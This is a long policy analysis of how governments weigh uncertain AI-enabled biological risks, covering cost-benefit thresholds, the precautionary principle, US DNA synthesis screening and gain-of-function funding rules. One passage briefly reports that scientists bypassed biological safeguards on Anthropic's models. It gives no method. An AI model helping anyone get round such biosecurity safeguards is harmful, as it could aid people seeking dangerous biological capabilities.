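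At $8.75 million per death, an average of 0.4 million deaths gives a loss of $3.5 trillion and a threshold of about 0.06 per cent for the example's package. An average of 4.5 million deaths gives a loss of about $39 trillion and a threshold of about 0.005 per cent, the same as the 25th-percentile forecast. The weight officials give to the worst epidemics can therefore matter as much as how likely they think an outbreak is. The record of natural epidemics may overstate the danger, since the forecasters Righetti cites thought the largest human-caused epidemics were far less likely than that record implies.

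A one-year estimate also understates the effect of an irreversible release. If publishing a model added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $1 trillion outbreak, the expected cost would be $1 billion every year until defences improved.

Finally, adding up costs and benefits doesn't show who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that such sums also ignore whether people chose a risk or had it imposed on them. Scientists, companies and patients waiting for treatments would bear much of the burden of restricting biology, while an epidemic could kill people anywhere. This affects what governments are willing to do, because a measure can be well worth paying for from the world's point of view but not from that of any single country. If a country paid for the whole package but would suffer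 only a twentieth of the losses, its threshold on purely national grounds would be 4 per cent, four times the 75th-percentile forecast.

### Expected value

The calculations so far follow the expected-value rule, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. When experts disagree, the rule uses the average of their probabilities, weighted by credibility. If the three forecasts in the example were equally credible, the average would be 0.435 per cent and the package would gain nearly $1.2 billion a year. The high forecast has the most influence on that result, because being wrong about a serious risk costs more than being wrong about a small one.

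Critics object that the rule requires probabilities even when nobody has good ones. Hansson calls the resulting mistake the "tuxedo fallacy", which means treating the world as though its odds were known, like those in a casino. The upper forecast in the example is 200 times the lower one, so the average depends mostly on how much weight officials give each. A precise answer can hide that choice, but officials must at least make it to do the calculation, and others can then challenge it.

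The rule also treats one loss of $1 trillion as no worse than a thousand losses of $1 billion. Most people are more cautious. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, points out that most would accept a certain loss of $20 rather than a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. Officials can allow for this caution by giving catastrophic losses extra weight in the expected-value calculation. If they counted the $1 trillion outbreak at twice its dollar cost, the threshold in the example would fall to 0.1 per cent.

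### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that a government should guard against serious harm before it has proof that the harm will occur. Versions of the principle vary widely in strength. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. A stronger version, in a statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States, places the burden of proof on those who propose a risky activity.

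In the example, under the weak version, officials could not reject the package merely because forecasts range from 0.005 to 1 per cent. They would still have to decide whether it was cost-effective, which again depends on the threshold. Sunstein calls the weak version a truism, though a useful one when companies demand certainty before they accept regulation. He suggests building on it by matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence justifies more research and stronger evidence justifies disclosure and then controls.

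The strong version, as Sunstein defines it, requires regulation wherever a harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A government that followed it would adopt the package under all three forecasts. Under the lowest, it would spend $40 for every dollar of expected damage it prevented. The strictest form would ban an activity until its supporters showed that it posed no appreciable risk. For AI in biology, that could mean a permanent ban, since no feasible trial could prove this.

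Sunstein's main objection is that the strong version can also forbid the restriction itself. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients can die waiting for drugs that would have helped them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In the example, the package might delay a vaccine, which is also a possible threat to health, so a government that took the strong version literally could neither adopt the package nor refuse it.

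Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that this objection applies to a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most formulations apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. It also cites the philosopher Daniel Steel, who found from historical cases that delays in regulation had often caused serious and lasting harm, while supposed cases of excessive precaution were often mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is a good reason to distrust demands for more proof, but the mild effects of a warning label tell us little about how much harm stopping medical research would do.

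*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong version partly because it makes companies investigate the risks they create. That is a good reason to apply it to AI developers, who know their models best and can afford to test them. But a government can require testing without presuming that a model should be banned until it passes. *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management of Modern Biotechnology* (Ahteensuu 2022) argues that the distinction between weak and strong is ambiguous. For instance, a rule that required only a mild response, but on very little evidence, would be hard to classify as either.

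Some philosophers have tried to make precaution exact with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the package halves the chance of an outbreak but does not rule one out, so its worst outcome is an outbreak plus the $1 billion already spent. That is worse than an outbreak alone, so maximin favours doing nothing. If officials instead compare average yearly losses at the highest of the three forecasts, the loss is $10 billion without the package and $6 billion with it, including its cost, so maximin favours adopting it. Maximin is a weak basis for policy because its recommendation can reverse when officials define the worst case differently.

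The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only where, among other conditions, probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable and people care little about gains beyond a guaranteed minimum. AI-enabled biology may meet the first of these conditions but not the second, because people care a great deal about new medicines.

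An alternative called minimax regret takes lost benefits into account. Officials work out how much worse off each option could leave them than the best choice would have, and pick the option with the smallest maximum loss. Adopting the package would leave them $975 million worse off than refusing it if the lowest forecast is right, while refusing it would leave them $4 billion worse off than adopting it if the highest is right, so under this rule they should adopt it. The weakness is that the most extreme forecasts determine the result, no matter how few people believe them.

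### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making starts from the available plans instead of a single best forecast. Analysts test each plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions to find where it works and where it fails, as RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains. Decision-makers then look for a plan that gives acceptable results under most of those sets, even if another plan would do better under the assumptions they think most likely.

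Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust approaches with expected-value reasoning and the precautionary principle. They used a computer model of a lake that could suddenly deteriorate if pollution passed a level nobody knew in advance. They tried three robust approaches: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, aiming for acceptable results across many futures, and keeping options open. All three identified similar strategies as the most robust. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when uncertainty is deep and there are plenty of options.

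The example so far includes only one package, which leaves little room for a robust choice. Suppose officials could instead adopt a lighter measure that costs $100 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk. Its threshold would be 0.05 per cent, a quarter of the full package's.

| Yearly risk | Do nothing | Lighter measure | Full package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 per cent | $0 | −$90 million | −$975 million |
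| 0.3 per cent | $0 | +$500 million | +$500 million |
| 1 per cent | $0 | +$1.9 billion | +$4 billion |

At the median forecast, the lighter measure and the full package do equally well. The lighter measure costs far less if the risk is tiny, but gives up $2.1 billion a year if the risk is high. Officials who wanted some protection without risking a large waste of money would choose the lighter measure. Those who gave equal weight to all three forecasts and wanted the best average result would choose the full package. Robust decision-making still requires someone to decide which results are acceptable and which assumptions to test.

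Righetti favours targeted safeguards even if AI greatly increases what individual attackers can do, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. He writes that the risk in his scenarios "demands action, but not overreaction". The case for starting small in the example is strongest if the full package would be hard to reverse. In the earlier five-year calculation, the risk is either 0.05 or 0.7 per cent, and officials learn which after a year. Starting with the lighter measure, then moving to the full package only if the risk proves high, yields $5.65 billion, which is $650 million more than waiting and nearly $1.3 billion more than adopting the full package permanently at the start.

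## How uncertainty leads to inaction, and what delay costs

A government can fail to adopt a worthwhile safeguard without ever deciding against it. Officials may ask for more evidence, leave the matter to another agency or accept a promise from industry, and each choice can look reasonable at the time. Synthesis screening in the United States is a well-documented example. Two presidents from different parties have ordered it, and leading DNA suppliers have asked Congress to require it. As of mid-November 2026, no federal law required it.

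### Twenty years of US synthesis screening

In 2002, scientists in New York State made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Two years later, the geneticist George Church proposed screening every DNA order, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Some suppliers were already checking orders by choice. The government issued its first guidance in 2010, and it was voluntary.

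In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a firmer rule, a screening framework that would require scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025 and a stricter second stage on 13 October 2026.

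On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. OSTP missed the deadline, and it became unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues write that the order cancelled the 2024 requirements. But Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still treated 13 October as a deadline eleven days beforehand, and noted that the government had not issued the promised guidance. The legislative news service Legis1 reported that even the Congressional Research Service could not determine in July 2026 whether OSTP had replaced the framework.

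Meanwhile, in January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would order a review of federal biosecurity powers and a plan to fill the gaps. In June an open letter asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the organisers.

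The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes it as stronger than the old framework. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

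It does not cover buyers without federal funding, who carry out an estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens, and a future president could revise it. A law could close both gaps, but as of 12 November, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Congress had passed neither S. 3741 nor a House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

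Part of this delay fits the definition of inaction. Both administrations had decided screening was worthwhile, so uncertainty about the risk does not explain why OSTP left the rules unclear for 15 months. OSTP could have kept the old framework clearly in force while it wrote a better one.

### Waiting for proof

In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a small fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Later that year a U.S. federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and a funding condition much like the one OSTP adopted in 2024. But the board found that scientists disagreed about how to define a dangerous sequence and how best to screen for one. A government working group then chose voluntary guidelines, partly because officials could update them easily as the science progressed.

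These officials were waiting for scientists to agree rather than for proof of harm, but the effect was similar. The board had thought a mandatory rule was possible despite the disagreement, and the government took 18 years to adopt the funding condition the board recommended.

A demand for proof of harm is even harder to satisfy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed biological safeguards on its models. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. The episode shows that a safeguard failed, but it does not prove that anyone attempted an attack. A legislator who insists on proof of harm would have to disregard it and wait for a worse incident before acting.

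Congress has sometimes acted much earlier. In 2004 it made the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, although experts at the time thought it very difficult to do. But the law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in the smallpox vaccine. Two years later, the advisory board called for the law's repeal.

### Reading a null result as safety

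Officials may also delay action because they mistake a null result, a failure to find a clear difference, for evidence that there is no danger. The Active Site trial is easy to misread this way, but it could have missed a substantial benefit from AI.

How long a null result remains valid also depends on its cause. SecureBio and RAND researchers later examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that a lack of tacit, hands-on knowledge was not the only obstacle. If it had been, the barrier might have lasted for years. But developers are trying to reduce incorrect advice in every new model, so some of the protection seen in 2025 may already be gone.

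### Divided responsibility

The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity. The main programme with enforceable legal penalties covers only listed pathogens and toxins. For everything else, oversight is a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance, so each agency can assume that closing a gap is someone else's job.

Under the November policy, NIST writes standards and tests suppliers, the FBI and other authorities receive reports of flagged orders, and funding agencies impose penalties. NIST's duties depend on available funding, so a shortfall in its budget could hold up the whole system. The policy's requirements apply to DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to the developers of AI design tools.

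More than a year after Trump's 2025 order, a letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked OSTP what additional authority, if any, it still needed from Congress. The review in S. 3741 might answer that question. But OSTP missed its deadline even though the order had made it responsible for the framework, so putting one office in charge is not enough by itself.

### Voluntary steps in place of rules

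Voluntary screening has achieved a good deal. In 2009 two large suppliers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check, but they withdrew the proposal within months after critics said it was less effective than the screening many firms already did. Later that year five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders.

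Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, calls the present screening arrangement largely "an honor system". He explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the sale. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without publicising it, but customers and regulators can't easily tell.

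In 2007, officials preferred guidance to a rule because they could revise it quickly, but the government did not revise its 2010 guidance until 2023. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that advances in technology had made the guidance outdated by then.

Industry support for legislation is good evidence that responsible suppliers can operate under it, but weaker evidence that any particular law would be well designed. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and so may gain from rules that keep competitors out.

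### Assessments that go out of date

Expert assessments of AI in biology can become outdated within a year or two. The National Academies' 2025 conclusion about virus design, for instance, already looks weaker now that AI has designed the genomes of 16 working bacteriophages. Officials who wait for a full assessment of the latest model before acting may never get one, because developers release another model before the assessors finish.

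Synthesis screening depends less on the latest model, but its software still needs maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which researchers tested screening software on proteins redesigned by AI and found a weakness. The software's makers had issued fixes before the study appeared. A government can likewise adopt a rule and update it, instead of waiting for the technology to settle. The November policy calls for a review at least every four years, which seems slow for AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to require one every two years.

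### Screening rules elsewhere

The United States is not unusually slow. Mehta and Hopkins compare its rules with those of other countries, and The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports more recent news from Britain.

| Place | Who must use or provide screening | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Buyers with federal life-sciences funding | Policy issued in November, with full effect in October 2027 |
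| European Union | Nobody yet | Proposed law would cover all suppliers, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody yet | Voluntary guidance since 2024; ministers are considering a law |
| China | Nobody yet | No national guidance, though some large suppliers belong to the international consortium |

Each government can argue that acting alone is pointless because customers could order from abroad. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. But US customers buy an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers want their business. Mehta and Hopkins think a US requirement could therefore reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. Their estimate is for a rule covering the whole US market, so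 the November policy will probably achieve less.

### Computational research: inaction or restraint?

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even to design "novel forms of biological agents", unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. The rules do apply when scientists propose to make or modify a dangerous organism that came out of computational research. OSTP is to convene a group from several agencies to monitor AI in biology.

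Those who see this as inaction can point out that a published design remains available to everyone. If a federally funded team publishes a dangerous design, the July policy cannot stop a privately funded laboratory from making it, and the November screening policy does not cover that laboratory's orders. Scientists who apply for federal funding must already declare in writing whether their proposed work is dangerous gain-of-function research, so the government could also have asked, at little cost, for a similar declaration about high-risk computational projects.

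The case for restraint is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and may not work if someone builds it. A ban on designing new biological agents would also have covered medically promising work such as the AI-designed bacteriophages. The government's rules apply when someone proposes to make a dangerous organism, so they leave much of the useful work alone.

The restraint argument is convincing against a ban but much less so against a light reporting requirement. Its strength also depends on what the monitoring group does. The policy creates the group but sets no deadline for it and doesn't specify what finding would lead to new rules. If the group defines that finding in advance, monitoring could prepare the government to act. Otherwise, officials could keep monitoring while the risk grew.

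### What a year of delay costs

In one expert survey, forecasters considered a scenario in which AI had become highly capable in biology. Two safeguards together cut the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the cost of a year without the safeguards would be

0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths

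Most years without the safeguards would bring no additional deaths, because the safeguards would prevent an epidemic only about once every 118 years. But if the scenario holds, the forecasts are right and every such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the average is at least 850 deaths a year. With the average death tolls that Righetti derived from past epidemics, 0.4 million to 4.5 million, the average would be between 3,400 and about 38,000 deaths a year.

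Righetti uses a value of $8.75 million per death, so 850 deaths come to about $7.4 billion. In this scenario, delaying the safeguards for a year would be justified only if they cost more than that, or if the wait produced something of comparable value.

The US government's late screening policy lost about a year of full screening for federally funded buyers, because the old framework was due to reach its stricter stage in October 2026 and the new policy takes full effect in October 2027. It would be wrong to attribute 850 deaths a year to this delay, since many suppliers screened anyway and the estimate depends on two safeguards and a scenario that may not have arrived. If the scenario had a one in four chance of holding during that year and screening would have provided half the benefit, the lost year would have meant about 106 expected deaths, or $930 million. Both fractions are invented,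 but they show that a delay can be expensive even when its estimated harm is heavily discounted.

### Delays that cannot be undone

The extra risk from starting screening late largely ends once suppliers begin to check orders, but any data or model weights released before a publication rule takes effect stay available afterward.

Suppose the government delays for a year, during which a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, and the release adds 100 expected deaths a year. If better defences take ten years to arrive, the release adds 1,000 expected deaths in total, though the government was only one year late.

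Published data can also become more dangerous as other technology improves. Scientists worked out poliovirus's genetic sequence in 1981. In 2002, the New York team recreated the virus from sequence data and commercially available DNA, without a natural sample. The sequence was valuable to science and publishing it was not necessarily a mistake, but by then nobody could have withdrawn it. Officials who assess a dataset therefore need to consider what people may be able to do with it decades later, which is much harder to predict than its present uses.

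### When waiting is worthwhile

The strongest argument for waiting is that a rule based on better knowledge may do more good. The smallpox law of 2004 supports this view, since a little more work on its definition might have excluded the vaccine virus. Mehta and Hopkins also point out that a screening mandate can become a formality if nobody can measure whether the screening works. Reliable ways to measure this are only now emerging, so the case for waiting was stronger in 2010 than it is today.

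Some of the recent delay may also prove worthwhile. If the November policy is 25 per cent more effective than the old framework would have been, it will make up for the lost year after four years in full effect. That gain wouldn't excuse the confusion in the meantime, because OSTP could have written the stronger policy without leaving the old one in doubt.

Waiting is worthwhile only if someone is gathering evidence that could change the decision, and only if that evidence arrives before the harm from delay outweighs its value. A pause to test a model before releasing its weights can easily meet these conditions. The case for still exempting privately funded buyers from DNA screening is much weaker. The government has already decided that checks are worthwhile for a university with a federal grant, and it is hard to imagine a study showing that they are pointless for a private company that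 orders the same DNA.

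## How uncertainty leads to excessive restriction, and what it costs research

Officials who cannot tell which experiments are dangerous may stop safe ones as well. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended grants to stop dangerous gain-of-function research. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among those suspended. A broad definition and a short deadline can lead officials to suspend such grants even if nobody believes that tuberculosis research will start a pandemic.

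### Reasoning from the worst case

The worst outcome of an experiment is often easy to imagine, but its probability is hard to estimate. An official may therefore assume the worst at every step, exaggerating the risk far more than is apparent.

Suppose an experiment could cause a pandemic only if a worker became infected, the infection spread outside the laboratory and health services failed to contain it. Experts' best guess for the probability of each step is one in 100, and their pessimistic estimate is one in ten. The probability of a pandemic is then one in a million using the best guesses and one in 1,000 using the pessimistic estimates. If a pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss rises from $1 million to $1 billion, although the estimate for each step rose only tenfold. An experiment worth $10 million would therefore pass a cost-benefit test that used the best guesses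 but fail one that used the pessimistic estimates.

The best guesses are too low to rely on, because they leave out the chance that the experts are wrong. If each pessimistic figure has a one in ten chance of being right, independently of the others, the average probability for each step is 1.9 per cent and the expected loss is about $7 million, so the experiment should still go ahead. But the three figures might be linked, perhaps because they all depend on how easily the virus spreads. If there is the same one in ten chance that all three are right, and otherwise all three are wrong, the expected loss is about $100 million and the official should refuse. An official who assumes the worst never finds out whether the figures are linked.

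### The chatbot alarm of 2023

Early warnings about chatbots often focused on the worst case. In 2023, experts told US policymakers that AI would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", according to *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Some legislators wanted a federal agency with broad powers over AI developers, and some experts wanted to ban open-source language models.

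By early 2024 the first studies had found little to support such measures. RAND got a null result on attack planning, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 improved accuracy mildly at most. A congressionally mandated commission concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon. ITIF argued that the early proposals would have stifled innovation without addressing the real biosecurity problems. It preferred strengthening rules that apply regardless of the technology an attacker uses.

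ITIF's case still looks strong for the models of 2023. A ban would have taken useful tools away from researchers for very little gain in safety. But ITIF also presented the experts' change of mind as a settled conclusion about language models in general, which the studies could not support. Tests of GPT-4 could not refute the warning that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had given Congress about what AI might do "in the next few years".

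Later evidence has been mixed. Models have overtaken virologists on written tests, but the Active Site trial found that they gave beginners at most a modest benefit in the laboratory. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have meanwhile become more cautious. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic did not think the model had crossed the company's higher threshold, which covers helping experts create new biological weapons. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, while Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical level.

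A ban in 2023 would therefore have been premature. Requiring developers to test each new model and report the results would have burdened research much less and produced evidence that both sides of the argument lacked.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Governments restricted laboratory research on pathogens long before they worried about chatbots. One long dispute began over experiments that made a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. In 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025).

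Researchers disagreed about how likely such work was to cause an accidental pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted tighter limits, put the risk far higher than Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had carried out some of the disputed experiments. The government also obtained an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Such estimates multiply uncertain figures for several steps, as in the example above, so moderate disagreements about each step can become an enormous one about the overall risk.

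Such disagreement makes a pause attractive because officials do not have to choose between the experts. It also makes one hard to end, since the experts may never agree. This pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued rules for deciding which experiments to fund. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the rules as the outcome of six years of debate. They allowed funding to resume if a department panel first weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals.

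Britschgi reports that critics of gain-of-function research complain that NIH kept funding risky coronavirus experiments in Wuhan during the pause, and that the new panel reviewed only a handful of projects and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. If they are right, the pause delayed some research while missing work that was at least as dangerous.

Whether the pause was excessive is still open to dispute. Three years of delay could easily have been worthwhile if the risk was as high as Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, but would have achieved almost nothing if it was as low as Fouchier estimated. The lack of an end date is easier to criticise, because officials could have set one in 2014 and extended it if they needed more time.

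### Executive Order 14292

The Biden administration issued a new oversight policy in May 2024, and universities prepared to start following it on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP, the White House science office, 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The same order also made the rules on DNA synthesis screening uncertain.

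The order set two conditions for dangerous gain-of-function research. The work had to seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an infectious agent more harmful or more resistant to treatment, and it had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences". The second condition is mainly what separates a serious danger from ordinary microbiology, since scientists who study drug resistance often deal with some version of the first. Yet the order did not specify how likely or how large the consequences had to be.

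A broad definition appeals to officials who are unsure where the danger lies, because they do not have to name the experiments they fear and cannot be accused of leaving one out. In this case, grant officers and scientists had to decide which experiments the definition covered, with less time and less guidance than the people who wrote the order. Several experts immediately called the order's wording vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch, who had long campaigned for tighter oversight, gave the order cautious support.

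On 18 June 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would suspend support for all research in the United States that met the definition. Scientists had 12 days, until 30 June, to find any such work that NIH had missed. The agency would accept no requests for exceptions, and the suspensions would last "at least until" the new government policy was in place.

NIH suspended about 40 projects the following month. Deputy director Matthew Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension in a letter that the journal Science obtained, according to Treatment Action Group. On 29 July the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, saying the suspensions would hold back treatments and diagnostic tests.

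Researchers who depend on grants have an interest in saying this, so the objections from people who wanted stricter rules are better evidence. They objected that the list included low-risk bacterial and fungal projects but almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have been on the list. He blamed NIH's virology staff for failing to report them. That accusation is unproven, but when people report on their own projects, those who read the definition broadly will tend to report more of them than those who read it narrowly.

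An exceptions procedure could have corrected many of the mistakes. A tuberculosis researcher could have explained why a project posed no pandemic threat, and a reviewer could have released the money within weeks. NIH refused all requests, giving up the easiest way to correct a definition that was too broad.

The pause had no end date, which made matters worse. OSTP's deadline for the new policy was 2 September 2025, so scientists could have expected a pause of about eleven weeks from NIH's June notice. OSTP finished the policy more than ten months late. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the research NIH had flagged under the notice was still suspended in August 2026. An official who supported an eleven-week precaution might not have supported one that lasted over a year, but the suspensions continued by default, so nobody had to make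 that second decision.

### The policy of July 2026

OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. The policy sorts federally funded research into four categories.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and could seriously harm society | None |
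| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: work that could potentially have such an outcome and do such harm | Possible, if an independent board finds that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad with an institution or person of concern | None |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Possible, after an assessment of the threat and of the institution |

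The U.S. Government has moved away from lists of regulated pathogens and towards judging the consequences of research. A list is easy to follow, but it misses any danger that its writers did not foresee. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the change because no number of lists could cover everything that biologists might discover. That is a good argument for broad categories, particularly when AI may suggest experiments that nobody has tried. But broad categories will also take in much more harmless work than a list does, so they need careful review.

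The policy protects useful research in several ways. It does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons, and it exempts most purely computational work. The review board should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. An agency can ask for a faster review if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the research is either critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared emergency. The faster review should take no more than 30 days.

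The government's main reason for the ban is that some experiments carry risks that no likely benefit can justify. When Trump signed the 2025 order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that dangerous gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics" and could cause one if a pathogen escaped. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work. In the U.S. Government's summary, officials also say that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard", and that they do not intend to impede basic or applied research.

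The American Society for Microbiology disputes this, saying the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that stopping them would leave the country less able to deal with outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and better training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). He saw some merit in the policy as a step towards making other countries meet American safety standards.

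Specialists in infection control are divided too. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the hospital infection-control director Shahbaz Salehi argued that prevention depends on studying the most threatening pathogens safely. The consultant Brenna Doran asked which gap in existing safeguards another committee would fill. Vangie Dennis, also a consultant, thought the policy reduced risk while still supporting science.

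The policy's text gives some support to the complaint about vagueness. The policy bans research that carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires review of research with only the potential for one. It defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, but does not specify where non-trivial ends and substantial begins. One university might treat a 5 per cent chance as substantial and abandon a project that another would send for review. The policy also requires a plan for managing the risks of potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Its definitions state that such a plan is not a way to allow that research, yet its table of categories allows the government to fund it after review.

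Lipsitch expects implementation to matter a great deal. He told Science that the possibilities "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. It is too early to tell how restrictive the policy will be in practice, because its planned start is in mid-November 2026. Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to establish the review board. For issuing guidance, the policy sets two different deadlines in separate parts, 17 November and 16 January 2027. The difference matters to scientists with suspended grants because the suspensions last until both the guidance and the review system exist.

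### Why institutions stop more than the rules require

Universities have reasons for caution besides the danger to the public. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, institutions must check all their life-sciences research against the new definitions and certify the results. A wrong certification could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, which prohibits false claims for government money.

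The penalties are mostly for too little caution. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function research can lose current federal funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The review board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not in a risky category. An institution that stops a safe experiment faces no comparable penalty or audit.

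Suppose a university receives $100 million a year in federal life-sciences funding and is considering a project worth $1 million. If it fears losing the full five years of funding, or $500 million, it would do better to drop the project whenever it saw more than a 0.2 per cent chance of that penalty, even if the experiment were perfectly safe and the only risk was a disagreement over definitions. The actual penalty may be much milder, which would raise this threshold, but until agencies show how they intend to punish honest mistakes, university lawyers have good reason to assume the maximum.

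Officials face similar pressure from public blame. If an approved experiment causes an outbreak, investigators can trace the decision to the official who made it. But if an official refuses an experiment that would have led to a vaccine, nobody can identify the patients the vaccine would have saved, because nobody knows the experiment would have worked. Even an official who wants to balance the two risks may hear about only one kind of mistake.

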